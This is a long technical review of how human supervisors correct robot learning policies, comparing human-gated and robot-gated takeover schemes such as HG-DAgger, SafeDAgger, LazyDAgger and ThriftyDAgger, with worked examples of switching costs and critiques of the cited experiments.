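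command = (1 − α) × last command before the takeover + α × operator's current command, where α = s/2 up to a maximum of 1.

If the robot's finger joint starts at 10 degrees and the operator holds theirs at 50, the robot's joint reaches 30 degrees after one second and 50 after two.

Rewinding makes up for late takeovers, since the correction can begin before the pen starts to slip. But the robot can only reverse its own movements. If the pen has turned between its fingers, moving the fingers back does not turn the pen back. For this reason the team collected no corrections for rotating a pen in the hand, one of its five tasks. A five-second buffer is also too short if the supervisor is away from the controls, or if the mistake began long before it became visible.

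Blending makes the handover smoother but not faster. During the two-second blend (60 commands), the robot's fingers lag behind the operator's. Kelly and colleagues warned that such a lag makes people overcorrect, although here it is brief and shrinks as the blend proceeds. The system records the operator's commands during the blend, not the mixture the robot carried out. The two are close only if the operator has matched the robot's pose well beforehand, so the alignment step protects the training data as well as the pen.

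Zhu, Yao and colleagues describe another recent system, HandITL, that avoids the need for alignment. It interprets the operator's hand movements relative to the robot's current pose, so the operator can start from any comfortable position. The team kept absolute commands so that demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own output would all mean the same thing.

Their experiments compare trained policies and don't time the handover with and without each aid, so they don't show whether the aids shorten L. They do give a rough upper limit on the handover time. Collecting 100 episodes with corrections took an estimated 3.9 hours of human work, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 ordinary demonstrations, or about 140 seconds per episode instead of 72. The handover takes only part of the extra 68 seconds, which also include watching the robot until it goes wrong, rewinding it and matching its pose.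 The operator always finishes the episode after taking over, which avoids the switch back to the robot but requires more actions from the operator.

### Letting a program make most of the corrections

A program can also save the supervisor time by making the routine corrections. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang and colleagues call this program an assistant expert. A person demonstrates the task once and marks which parts of the movement take place close to an object. The assistant then finds the object in a new camera image, works out how far it has moved or turned since the demonstration, and applies the same change to the demonstrated path. In two simulated tasks, the assistant succeeded 92 and 89 per cent of the time without help.

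The assistant produces most of the initial demonstrations, from which the team trains an ordinary neural network policy. The assistant then helps correct that policy over four rounds. Before every block of eight actions, the system randomly chooses whether the assistant or the policy will act. It chooses the assistant with probability 0.7 in the first round, 0.49 in the second, and about 0.34 and 0.24 in the last two. Close to an object, where mistakes matter most, the assistant always acts unless the person takes over. The scheme resembles DAgger's mixing parameter, but control alternates between two programs, so the random changes don't disturb a human driver. The person takes over only if the attempt is about to fail.

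Although the human share of actions fell nine- to tenfold, average success rates stayed within four percentage points of those for three standard methods. Participants also rated their workload with the Raw-TLX questionnaire, on which lower scores mean less demanding work.

| Task | Standard method with the lowest overall workload | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a basketball through a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
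| Put chicken in a saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup (real robot) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker (real robot) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The workload scores fell by slightly more than half, while the number of human actions fell much more. A questionnaire score need not fall in proportion to the work, but the remaining workload is what one would expect if watching and stepping in are tiring even when there is little steering to do. Only ten people took part in the simulated tasks and five in the real-robot tasks, and they almost certainly noticed which method left them less to do. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are significant at the 0.01 level. With one rating each from five people, their test cannot give an exact p-value below 0.03, so that level can't apply to each real-robot task separately unless the researchers counted several ratings per person.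 The reduction is large and consistent enough to be credible, but its exact size is uncertain.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a program decide when to help. The robot learns from corrections and by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error from a reward for success. At intervals, a second network chooses which of three controllers will act next. One is the policy itself. Another steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration. The third, called CodePolicy, combines ready-made movements such as reaching and gripping into a plan for the task. The network learns from experience which choice leads to success, with a small penalty for calling either helper or for letting any controller run too long. The system sometimes makes the policy work alone, because a reliable helper could otherwise hide the policy's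 progress.

Across five real tasks, a person controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent under HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the corrections. The final policies succeeded 89.67 per cent of the time, compared with 83.67 per cent for HIL-SERL. The helpers and the person together still controlled 56.04 per cent of the steps. On one task, moving a ring from one place to another, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as it improved.

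These percentages count only steps under human control. They leave out the time the supervisor spends standing by and the work of preparing the CodePolicy. The method depends on the CodePolicy, and in tests on two tasks, policies trained without it never succeeded. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety measure, mainly for the early stages of training, when the policy may do something dangerous.

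The percentages also don't measure how often the person had to switch. Training on the ring task took about 82,000 steps in 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.30 per cent of them, or roughly 24 seconds in total. If those 24 seconds were split across eight takeovers, switching to the robot and back would add 38 seconds, based on the middle estimate in the table above. The person would then spend more time switching than correcting the robot, but both would be small compared with two hours of standing by.

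## Who should decide when the person takes over?

Some designers let the supervisor decide when to take over, and others build that decision into the robot. With a human gate, the supervisor watches the robot and has to keep judging whether to step in. With a robot gate, the robot monitors itself and calls the supervisor, who can do something else in the meantime.

### The driver takes the wheel

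Many human-gated methods follow HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues developed for a car. They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 of a driver's actions, then let it drive while the driver watched. When the driver thought the car was getting into danger, they took full control by turning the steering wheel, drove until the car was safe again, and pressed a button to return control to the policy. The system stored data only while the driver was in control. After collecting about 2,000 new actions, it added them to the earlier data and trained the next policy. In the last of five rounds, the driver supplied fewer actions because they seldom had to take over.

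The car had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or behaviour cloning for the same number of human actions. Counting human actions favours HG-DAgger, though, because DAgger gets a label from every step but HG-DAgger gets none while the policy drives. The driver therefore has to supervise more driving to supply the same 2,000 actions.

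The team repeated the experiment with a real car and simulated obstacles. In 5,000 time steps of testing, roughly a kilometre, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. A car that averages one collision per kilometre has a better than one-in-three chance of driving a kilometre without any, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could be luck. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

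HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to learn where the policy is likely to fail. The policy is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained for the same job. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and to disagree elsewhere. If v₁ is the variance of their steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speed commands, the policy's "doubt" is

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

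The system records the doubt at every takeover and sets the safety threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. After 40 takeovers, for example, it averages the last ten. It uses the latest values because they come from the policies that most resemble the finished one.

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold by starting the finished policy in awkward simulated positions, with obstacles less than eight metres ahead in both lanes. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when its initial doubt was below the threshold and 7.5 when it was above. The threshold did not determine who drove during training, but the researchers suggest that a later system could use it to switch to a more cautious controller. If the drivers tended to take over late, the recorded doubt might be higher than it was when the trouble began, and such a system would also react late.

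### The cost of watching

Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. People who can do so at first may not keep it up. In 1948 the psychologist Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional events. His work and later studies found that people become less likely to notice brief targets the longer they watch, as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

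According to research summarised in *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the targets are rare, as when watching an automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for hazards during a simulated automated drive. They detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up with a 40-minute simulation, accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 per cent, according to New Atlas.

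A robot fails often early in training, so its supervisor has plenty to do. As the policy improves, failures become rarer and the job becomes more like watching a radar screen. Human gating is therefore probably least reliable late in training, though the effect may be larger or smaller for robot supervisors than in the driving figures.

Knowing why people miss things would also help. Klein and Feltmate distinguish between a loss of sensitivity, where watchers get worse at telling targets from everything else, and a stricter criterion, where they want stronger evidence before they respond. A supervisor with a stricter criterion would still see the gripper slipping but would give the robot longer to recover, and so would take over later. Late takeovers made the training data less useful in the walking-robot experiments.

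With human gating, the supervisor also has to decide when to hand control back. Hoque and colleagues point out that doing this at the right time requires the supervisor to guess how the robot will behave next.

### A robot that asks when it is unsure

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) let a simulated car ask for help. The car drove at 60 miles an hour among slower traffic and could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Before each action, it applied two tests to decide whether to ask.

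The first test checks whether the situation is familiar. The program measures the distance from the current state to the most similar training example, and the car may act only if this is less than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. The second test checks whether the choice of action is clear. The program sets some examples aside, runs the policy on them, and averages its confidence in the answers it gets wrong. This average is the threshold. If the wrong answers had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the car may act alone only when the policy's confidence is above 0.6. Each boundary between actions has its own threshold. The distance test is necessary because a policy can be highly confident in a state unlike any of its training examples, such as one in the empty middle of a ring of examples.

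If the car fails either test, it pauses and waits for the teacher. In the complete method, called confidence-based autonomy, the teacher also watches and can correct an action the car has already taken. Chernova and Veloso compared this method with four alternatives, all starting from the same 300 examples.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Share of final test spent in collision |
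|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Car and teacher together | 703 | 0% |

The car needed fewer demonstrations when it asked for them than when a teacher had to guess what it needed, but only the two methods with corrections eliminated collisions. The remaining mistakes were mostly lane changes too close to another car. The policy was fully confident in these lane changes, so it never asked for help with them. In the complete method, the car's requests produced 83 per cent of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections made up 73 per cent of the last 100.

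Using only the teacher's corrections took 156 fewer demonstrations than the complete method, but the car collided 278 times during training, compared with 188, and the teacher had to watch constantly. The only teacher was one of the researchers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The division of labour between robot and teacher is plausible, since a robot that requests help only when it is uncertain will not request it for mistakes it makes confidently.

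### Predicting disagreement

The simulated car chose among three actions, but most robots have continuous commands, such as a steering angle. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore estimates how far the robot's proposed action is from the one the supervisor would take in the same state. It estimates this distance, called the action discrepancy, without asking the supervisor each time.

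A second network, the safety classifier, is trained on images paired with the supervisor's recorded steering. Each image is labelled by steering alone, ignoring braking. The label is "unsafe" if the squared difference between the supervisor's steering and the policy's exceeds 0.0025, and "safe" otherwise. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the policy may differ by up to 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the full range. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe.

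After this preparation, each round has three steps:

1. At every time step, the classifier examines the current camera image. If it predicts "safe", the policy drives, and otherwise the supervisor does.
2. The system keeps only the images that the classifier marked unsafe, together with the supervisor's actions.
3. The policy trains on the enlarged dataset, and the classifier then trains again on the new policy's errors.

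Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the supervisor. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly without help on three unfamiliar tracks, judged by laps completed and collision damage. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of newly labelled images. With the classifier switched on, even the initial cloned policy drove perfectly, although the supervisor drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

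Unlike a program, a person cannot take over instantly. Zhang and Cho also trained a classifier to predict the discrepancy one second ahead, with similar results, but drivers need more than a second on average to take over. The experiments therefore support using SafeDAgger to choose training data, but they provide much less evidence about whether a person could work with its gate.

### Asking several networks

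A small discrepancy is not always safe. A car can tolerate less deviation from the right steering angle close to a wall than on an open road. A policy may also match the supervisor by accident. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a second condition based on disagreement within an ensemble. HG-DAgger later adopted this idea for its measure of doubt.

Suppose the supervisor would steer 10 degrees to the right. Five networks propose 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees in one situation, and −20, 0, 10, 20 and 40 in another. The average is 10 both times, so the discrepancy from the supervisor's action is zero. But the variance is 2 in the first case and 400 in the second, where the correct average is a coincidence. EnsembleDAgger lets the robot act only if both the squared discrepancy and the variance are below their thresholds.

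Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on the task of holding a simulated pendulum upright. They set the thresholds so that each condition let the policy act in the same share of possible states. The states allowed by the variance condition lay close to the training data, while those allowed by the discrepancy condition were scattered and included dangerous states where policy and supervisor agreed by chance. The variance condition also produced policies that could steady the pendulum from a much wider range of starting positions. On a simulated running robot, it also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training. Using both conditions was safer than using either alone, but improved the final policy only slightly, and only at one setting.

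The system can check the discrepancy condition only if the supervisor supplies an action. EnsembleDAgger needs that action whenever the networks agree, which in a well-trained policy is most of the time, so a person would have to keep steering even while the robot was in control. Using the variance condition alone avoids this, but it treats familiar states as safe. When a robot regularly has to reach past a fragile object, the state may be familiar and still leave little room for error.

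### Why one threshold makes control flip

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to call the supervisor and to send them away again, and checks it at every step. Consider an invented sequence of predicted discrepancies with a threshold of 0.25. (SafeDAgger's classifier outputs a probability of being unsafe, with a cut-off at one half, but the effect is the same.)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
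|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted discrepancy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| In control | robot | robot | person | robot | person | robot | person | person | robot | robot |

Control switches six times, and the supervisor performs four actions, so the burden is 6L + 4. If the supervisor had kept control from step 3 to step 8, the burden would have been 2L + 6. With L = 5, this would reduce the burden from 34 to 16. At 30 decisions a second, the sequence lasts a third of a second, so the robot would no longer need help by the time a person reached the controls.

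The predicted discrepancy can easily hover around the threshold like this. When the supervisor acts, the robot moves back towards familiar states and the discrepancy falls. Once it is below 0.25, the robot resumes control, and the weakness that caused the problem pushes the discrepancy up again. Classifier errors add to the switching, since a single premature "safe" prediction ends the intervention. Hoque and colleagues found that SafeDAgger tends to switch frequently in practice for this reason.

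Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would turn this sequence into one long intervention, but other sequences would hover around 0.20. LazyDAgger instead uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for requesting help.

Abruptly switching from one controller's commands to another's can also destabilise a moving robot, as Kobayashi (2025) notes in *CubeDAgger*. He adds that people respond late whether they or the robot choose when to switch. His method avoids abrupt handovers by blending the proposals of several networks and the supervisor into one command. In 30 minutes, a person used it to teach a four-legged robot to scoop up balls with a net. However, the supervisor has to supply actions throughout and has only partial control, which Kelly and colleagues blame for poor labels.

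### What the person sees and the robot doesn't

A robot gate often shares the weaknesses of the policy it monitors. SafeDAgger's classifier receives only the features that the driving network extracts from the camera image, so if those features leave out a faint lane marking, the classifier may never learn that the marking matters. A person can look at the scene from another angle, hear a motor strain, or know that the cup on the table is full. This is a strong reason to keep someone watching when a new policy runs on an expensive robot.

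The case for robot gating depends on what else the person could be doing. Chernova and Veloso's car stops when its confidence is low, so it can wait while the teacher helps another learner. Chernova and Veloso used this to teach several robots at once. The advantage disappears if the task can't pause, or if the robot makes so many confident mistakes that someone has to watch it anyway.

### Human gating in 2026

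Researchers who train VLA policies in 2026 still often let the human supervisor decide when to take over. Su and colleagues chose human gating for their laundry-folding robot because it spares the supervisor from labelling under mixed control and collects corrections where the policy fails. They did not compare it with a robot gate, so their good results don't show that human gating was better.

Computation is probably another reason. Menda and colleagues note that the computation for an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks. Five networks with 16 units per layer, as in their running-robot experiment, need little computation, but five copies of a large pretrained policy need a lot. A human gate needs neither extra networks nor a threshold, while gates designed for VLA policies have to use signs of trouble that take less computation to detect.

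Often the person has to be present even if the robot can ask for help. In *ALOE* (2026), for example, a robot learns tasks that include handling a phone. An operator watches each attempt and steps in if the robot is about to drop or damage the phone. When an attempt fails in some other way, the operator recreates the scene at the point of failure and demonstrates how to finish the task.

Su and colleagues also use the intervention rate to judge whether the robot needs more corrections. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of intervention data for a box-folding robot dropped from about 30 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the second. But the intervention rate also falls if a tired supervisor misses failures or waits longer before stepping in. Testing the policy separately, without a supervisor, would show whether it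 had improved.

Human gating becomes difficult as the number of robots grows. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that interventions on physical robots take up hardware and operators' time, which limits how many can run in parallel. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained policies on up to 96 robots, used HG-DAgger only to prepare the initial policy for each task. After that, the robots learned from their own successful attempts. Operators no longer corrected them but still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

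## How does LazyDAgger reduce the number of switches?

LazyDAgger is designed to reduce the rapid switching of control that SafeDAgger's single threshold causes. It calls the supervisor the same way SafeDAgger does but returns control to the robot differently. Hoque and colleagues named it after lazy evaluation, a programming technique that computes an expression's value only when the program needs it. LazyDAgger similarly aims to switch control only when needed.

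### The algorithm, step by step

The supervisor first demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning turns the demonstrations into a policy. As in SafeDAgger, a classifier then learns to predict where the policy's action will differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount, the call threshold. LazyDAgger adds a return threshold, which is normally lower. Every episode starts with the robot in control, and each time step goes like this:

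1. The policy proposes an action. If the robot is in control, the classifier examines the situation. If it predicts a discrepancy below the call threshold, the robot carries out its own action and the time step ends. Otherwise the system calls the supervisor.
2. The supervisor chooses an action, and the system stores it as the correct one for this state.
3. The robot carries out the supervisor's action with a small random error added.
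4. The system compares the supervisor's action, without the error, to the one the policy proposed. If the distance between them is below the return threshold, the robot has control at the next time step. If not, the supervisor keeps it.

Both the policy and the classifier later train again on the enlarged dataset.

The comparison in step 4 requires no extra work from the supervisor, who is already choosing actions, and the policy can compute a proposal without carrying it out. The system can therefore measure the discrepancy while the supervisor is in control. It needs the classifier's estimate only while the robot is in control, whereas SafeDAgger relies on the estimate throughout.

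The gap between the two thresholds is an example of hysteresis, which also keeps a thermostat from switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it unchanged in between. In LazyDAgger, whichever of the robot and the supervisor has control keeps it while the discrepancy is between the two thresholds. The stricter return threshold also makes it less likely that a policy gets control back because its action happened to match the supervisor's.

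### One sequence under three gates

The invented sequence below separates the effect of measuring the discrepancy from the effect of the stricter threshold. The call threshold is 0.25 throughout. "Measured return" is an intermediate version that measures the discrepancy as LazyDAgger does but returns control at 0.25, whereas LazyDAgger returns it at 0.10.

| Step | Predicted discrepancy | Actual discrepancy | SafeDAgger | Measured return | LazyDAgger |
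|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | robot | robot | robot |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 | person | person | person |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | robot | person | person |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.27 | person | person | person |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | person | person | person |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | robot | robot | person |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.24 | person | person | person |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | robot | robot | person |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.08 | robot | robot | person |
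| 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | robot | robot | robot |
| 11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | person | person | person |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | robot | robot | robot |

SafeDAgger switches control eight times and needs five human actions, so its burden is 8L + 5. It returns control at step 3, when the policy's actions differ most from the supervisor's, because the classifier underestimates the discrepancy there. Measuring the discrepancy prevents this mistake and brings the burden to 6L + 6. The stricter return threshold then merges two interventions into one, which brings the burden to 4L + 9.

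With L = 5, the burden is 45 for SafeDAgger, 36 for the halfway version and 29 for LazyDAgger. With L = 1, it is 13 for both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, and 12 for the halfway version. In this example, LazyDAgger's longer interventions don't reduce the burden on a supervisor who can switch almost instantly.

LazyDAgger responds to the false alarm at step 11 because the classifier still triggers interventions, but ends the intervention after one action. For simplicity, the table gives all three gates the same discrepancies. In reality, the robot would reach different states depending on who was in control.

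### How large should the gap be?

A designer sets LazyDAgger's thresholds by hand, and L plays no part in them. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, instead derive the conditions for switching from its cost. They model a person and an autonomous controller that share one goal and take turns at the controls. Let G be the future cost that the team would save by having the person in control instead of the machine. A switch costs the person h and the machine a, and p is the probability that the person actually steps in when they should but the machine hasn't asked. For a system with one state variable, and if p is at least h/(h + a), the best rule is:

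- the person takes over when G ≥ h/p,
- the person hands back control when G ≤ −(h + a).

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the person should take over when G reaches 0.43 and hand back control when it falls to −0.5. In between, whoever has control should keep it. If there were no switching cost, both limits would be zero. The higher the cost, the wider the gap between them should be, so a LazyDAgger designer who expects slow handovers has reason to choose a lower return threshold.

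The model assumes linear dynamics and known costs, and its test used a simulated person and a simulated drone, which had to descend to a set height in 30 steps. The optimal rule's average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person always flew and 55.3 for a rule with a single threshold on the tracking error. The optimal rule switched 1.8 times per flight and the single-threshold rule only 0.92 times, so the lower cost came from switching at better moments rather than switching less.

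The gap between the thresholds for calling for help and returning control varies widely between systems. *Reward-DAgger* (Li and colleagues) leaves the supervisor in control until the episode ends, which amounts to a return threshold that the robot can never meet. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow gap. Its system estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task, calls for help when the estimate falls below a threshold, and returns control when the estimate is 0.05 above that threshold. The helper is a software agent built on GPT-6-Astra, so a long intervention uses computing time instead of a person's attention.

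### Why add errors to the supervisor's actions?

The longer a competent supervisor stays in control, the more the data resemble ordinary demonstrations, which gives the robot fewer corrections to learn from. The random error in step 3 compensates for this by giving the supervisor small mistakes to correct. For example, if the supervisor tells the robot to move the gripper 10 centimetres and it moves 11, the system stores 10 as the correct action. The supervisor's next action then shows how to correct for the extra centimetre.

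*DART* (Laskey, 2017) proposed adding such noise to complete demonstrations, as an alternative to letting an untrained robot make its own mistakes. DART adjusts the amount of noise to approximate the trained policy's errors, whereas LazyDAgger uses an amount fixed by the designer and adds it only during interventions. During training on simulated robots with many joints, such as a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 per cent less than the supervisor.

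The theorem by Zhang and colleagues on noisy demonstrations supports the idea, but it covers only demonstrations by the supervisor, not a mix of robot and human control.

A person may be disturbed when the robot does something slightly different from what they ordered, but a program isn't. Kelly and colleagues argued that people give worse labels when they lack full control. But Laskey also had people teach a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, and DART's policies performed 62 per cent better on average than those from behaviour cloning. Noisy controls evidently did not ruin the teaching, although the experiment didn't measure any harm to the labels separately from the benefit of more varied data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) generates new pairs of observation and action from existing demonstrations, so nobody has to work with noisy controls.

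### Results in simulation

Hoque and colleagues first compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated locomotion tasks. The supervisor was a program that could already do each task. LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer context switches than SafeDAgger on the three tasks, and its policies performed about as well or better. The cutoff latencies for the same tasks were 0, 4.3 and 7.6, respectively.

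On the task with a cutoff of 0, LazyDAgger needed fewer switches and no more human actions than SafeDAgger, so it reduced the burden at any latency. On the other two tasks, the supervisor performed 4.3 and 7.6 extra actions for every switch avoided. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, those cutoffs are 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, well below even the low estimate of 0.8 seconds per switch from the takeover studies. At five actions a second, the cutoffs are 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so a supervisor who switches quickly might be better off with SafeDAgger.

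The team also tested LazyDAgger on a simulated robot that smooths a crumpled cloth. In each action, the robot grips the cloth at one point and pulls it, so an episode contains few actions and each takes a long time. The supervisor was again a program. LazyDAgger needed fewer switches but more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger. The cutoff latency was 1.5.

That number may be harder to exceed than 4.3 or 7.6, even though it is smaller. If a person needed five seconds for each pull, the cutoff would be 7.5 seconds per switch. The high estimate from the takeover studies is only 5.3 seconds, so LazyDAgger would take more of the person's time than SafeDAgger. With the middle estimate of 2.4 seconds, LazyDAgger would save time only if each pull took the person less than 1.6 seconds.

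### Ten trials with a real cloth

In the physical experiment, a person supervised a two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The policy did not learn during the trials, so the experiment tested the gates only as ways of getting help while the robot worked.

| Ten trials per gate | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Context switches | 53 | 21 |
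| Human actions | 34 | 43 |

The cutoff latency calculated from these counts is 9/32, or about 0.28. At L = 1, the ten trials took 64 units of the supervisor's time with LazyDAgger and 87 with SafeDAgger.

The cutoff does not account for how many trials succeeded. SafeDAgger needed 26.5 switches and 17 human actions per completed cloth, while LazyDAgger needed 2.6 switches and 5.4 actions. LazyDAgger therefore required less work from the human per completed cloth, even if switching took no time.

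The counts may also explain why LazyDAgger succeeded more often. A trial can end with either the robot or the person in control, so SafeDAgger's 53 switches correspond to between 27 and 31 takeovers by the person, and LazyDAgger's 21 to between 11 and 15. The person therefore performed about 1.1 to 1.3 actions per takeover under SafeDAgger and 2.9 to 3.9 under LazyDAgger. After a single pull, the cloth may still have been in a state the policy handled badly, and the policy could undo what the person had just done.

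If the two gates were equally good, a difference of at least six successes would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of such experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But ten trials on one task give only a rough idea of the size of the advantage. Hoque and colleagues report the opposite order in *ThriftyDAgger* for the simulated ring-and-peg task, where, with human help available after training, LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and SafeDAgger in 17.

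### Which change made the difference?

In both the simulated and the physical fabric experiments, Hoque and colleagues set LazyDAgger's return threshold equal to its call threshold, so hysteresis can't explain the results. Noise can't explain the physical result either, because its purpose is to produce better training data and the policy wasn't training. The remaining possible explanations are the use of the measured discrepancy, as in the halfway version in the table, and the level of the call threshold.

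The team set SafeDAgger's call threshold using Zhang and Cho's rule of marking about a fifth of the examples as unsafe. For LazyDAgger, they tuned the threshold and ended up with a higher one. LazyDAgger's threshold was also higher in the ring-and-peg experiments, at 0.015 compared with 0.008 for SafeDAgger.

A higher call threshold can reduce switching by itself. With a threshold of 0.275 instead of 0.25, SafeDAgger would call the supervisor only at step 4 of the invented sequence. Its switches would fall from eight to two and its human actions from five to one, but the robot would act alone at steps 2 and 3, where the actual discrepancy is largest. A comparison would have to give both methods the same call threshold, or tune both with equal care, to show how much LazyDAgger's other changes contribute.

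Hoque and colleagues also tested LazyDAgger with parts removed in the locomotion simulations. One variant let the classifier decide when to return control, and another added no noise. The complete method produced better policies than either variant, except on one task where the first variant did about as well. But the complete method also used more supervisor actions, so its policies had more examples to learn from. And because the classifier learns to recognise a single threshold, the first variant probably removes both the stricter threshold and the measured discrepancy, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

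Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), a different group, provide better evidence on the return threshold in *TubeDAgger*. They ran LazyDAgger five times with each of several pairs of thresholds, again with programs as supervisors. The table gives the rewards that the trained policies earned without help on three of the tasks.

| Call threshold | Return threshold | Four-legged "ant" | Running "half-cheetah" | Double pendulum |
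|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 8,018 | 9,676 | 8,863 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7,963 | 9,561 | 8,953 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5,885 | 8,645 | 2,692 |

Halving the call threshold made almost no difference, but raising the return threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the reward on all three tasks. On the easier single pendulum, all three settings earned the full reward of 1,000. How long the supervisor stays in control therefore seems to matter more for learning than how readily the robot calls them, at least within this range. A strict return threshold presumably helps in part because it produces more human actions.

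The same experiments cast doubt on the exact size of the reductions in switching. Lemmel and colleagues counted how many times control switched before the policy had learned each task. For the half-cheetah, LazyDAgger averaged 536 switches, with a standard deviation of 357 between runs. Hoque and colleagues averaged over only three runs with different random seeds. If their runs varied as much, each average would have a standard error of nearly 40 per cent, and reductions of 46 or 56 per cent would be quite uncertain. Lemmel and colleagues did not test SafeDAgger, so they could not check those reductions directly. Their counts are also unreliable, since a second table in the same paper gives 316 switches for the half-cheetah instead of 536.

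Their method, TubeDAgger, replaces the classifier with a "tube" around the supervisor's usual path through the task. It keeps the two thresholds, calling the supervisor when the robot strays too far from the centre of the tube and returning control when the robot is well inside it. TubeDAgger switched less often than LazyDAgger in both tables, but its half-cheetah policy scored lower, at 9,135 compared with 10,197. The method also requires knowing how far along the path the robot should be at each moment, which is difficult when the time a task takes varies between attempts.

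### People are less consistent than programs

Using a program as supervisor may make LazyDAgger's return rule look easier to satisfy than it is with a person. Suppose a person turns a joint by 10 degrees on average in some situation, but the angle varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A robot that always turns the joint by 10 degrees has learned as much as it can. If the return threshold were 1 degree, a program that also always chose 10 degrees would return control immediately, but the robot would get control back from the person on only about 38 per cent of time steps. If it had to match the person on five such joints at once, the chance would fall below 1 per cent.

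A return threshold tuned on programmed supervisors could therefore keep a person at the controls long after the robot has stopped needing them. Measuring how much the person's actions vary and setting the threshold above that level would address this. The physical experiment provides little evidence on this, because it used equal thresholds and a single slow task.

Hoque and colleagues also did not measure L. For the physical robot, a cutoff of 0.28 would be 1.4 seconds per switch if each human action took five seconds, which is between the low and middle estimates from the takeover studies. The person and the robot switched control 74 times in those twenty trials, and timing those switches would have shown whether they were above or below the cutoff.

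## How can a robot keep its requests within a budget?

A designer who sets LazyDAgger's thresholds by hand finds out how often the robot will call for help only once it is running. With ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced later the same year, the supervisor states how often the robot may call, and the algorithm looks for thresholds that should produce about that many requests. It decides when to call using estimates of novelty and risk instead of the predicted action discrepancy.

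### Why discrepancy can mislead

Suppose a policy always moves a ring 5 millimetres to the left of where the supervisor would. This does no harm in open space, but the ring jams when it has to fit over a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. A gate that requests help based only on the discrepancy between the policy's and supervisor's actions responds the same way in both cases.

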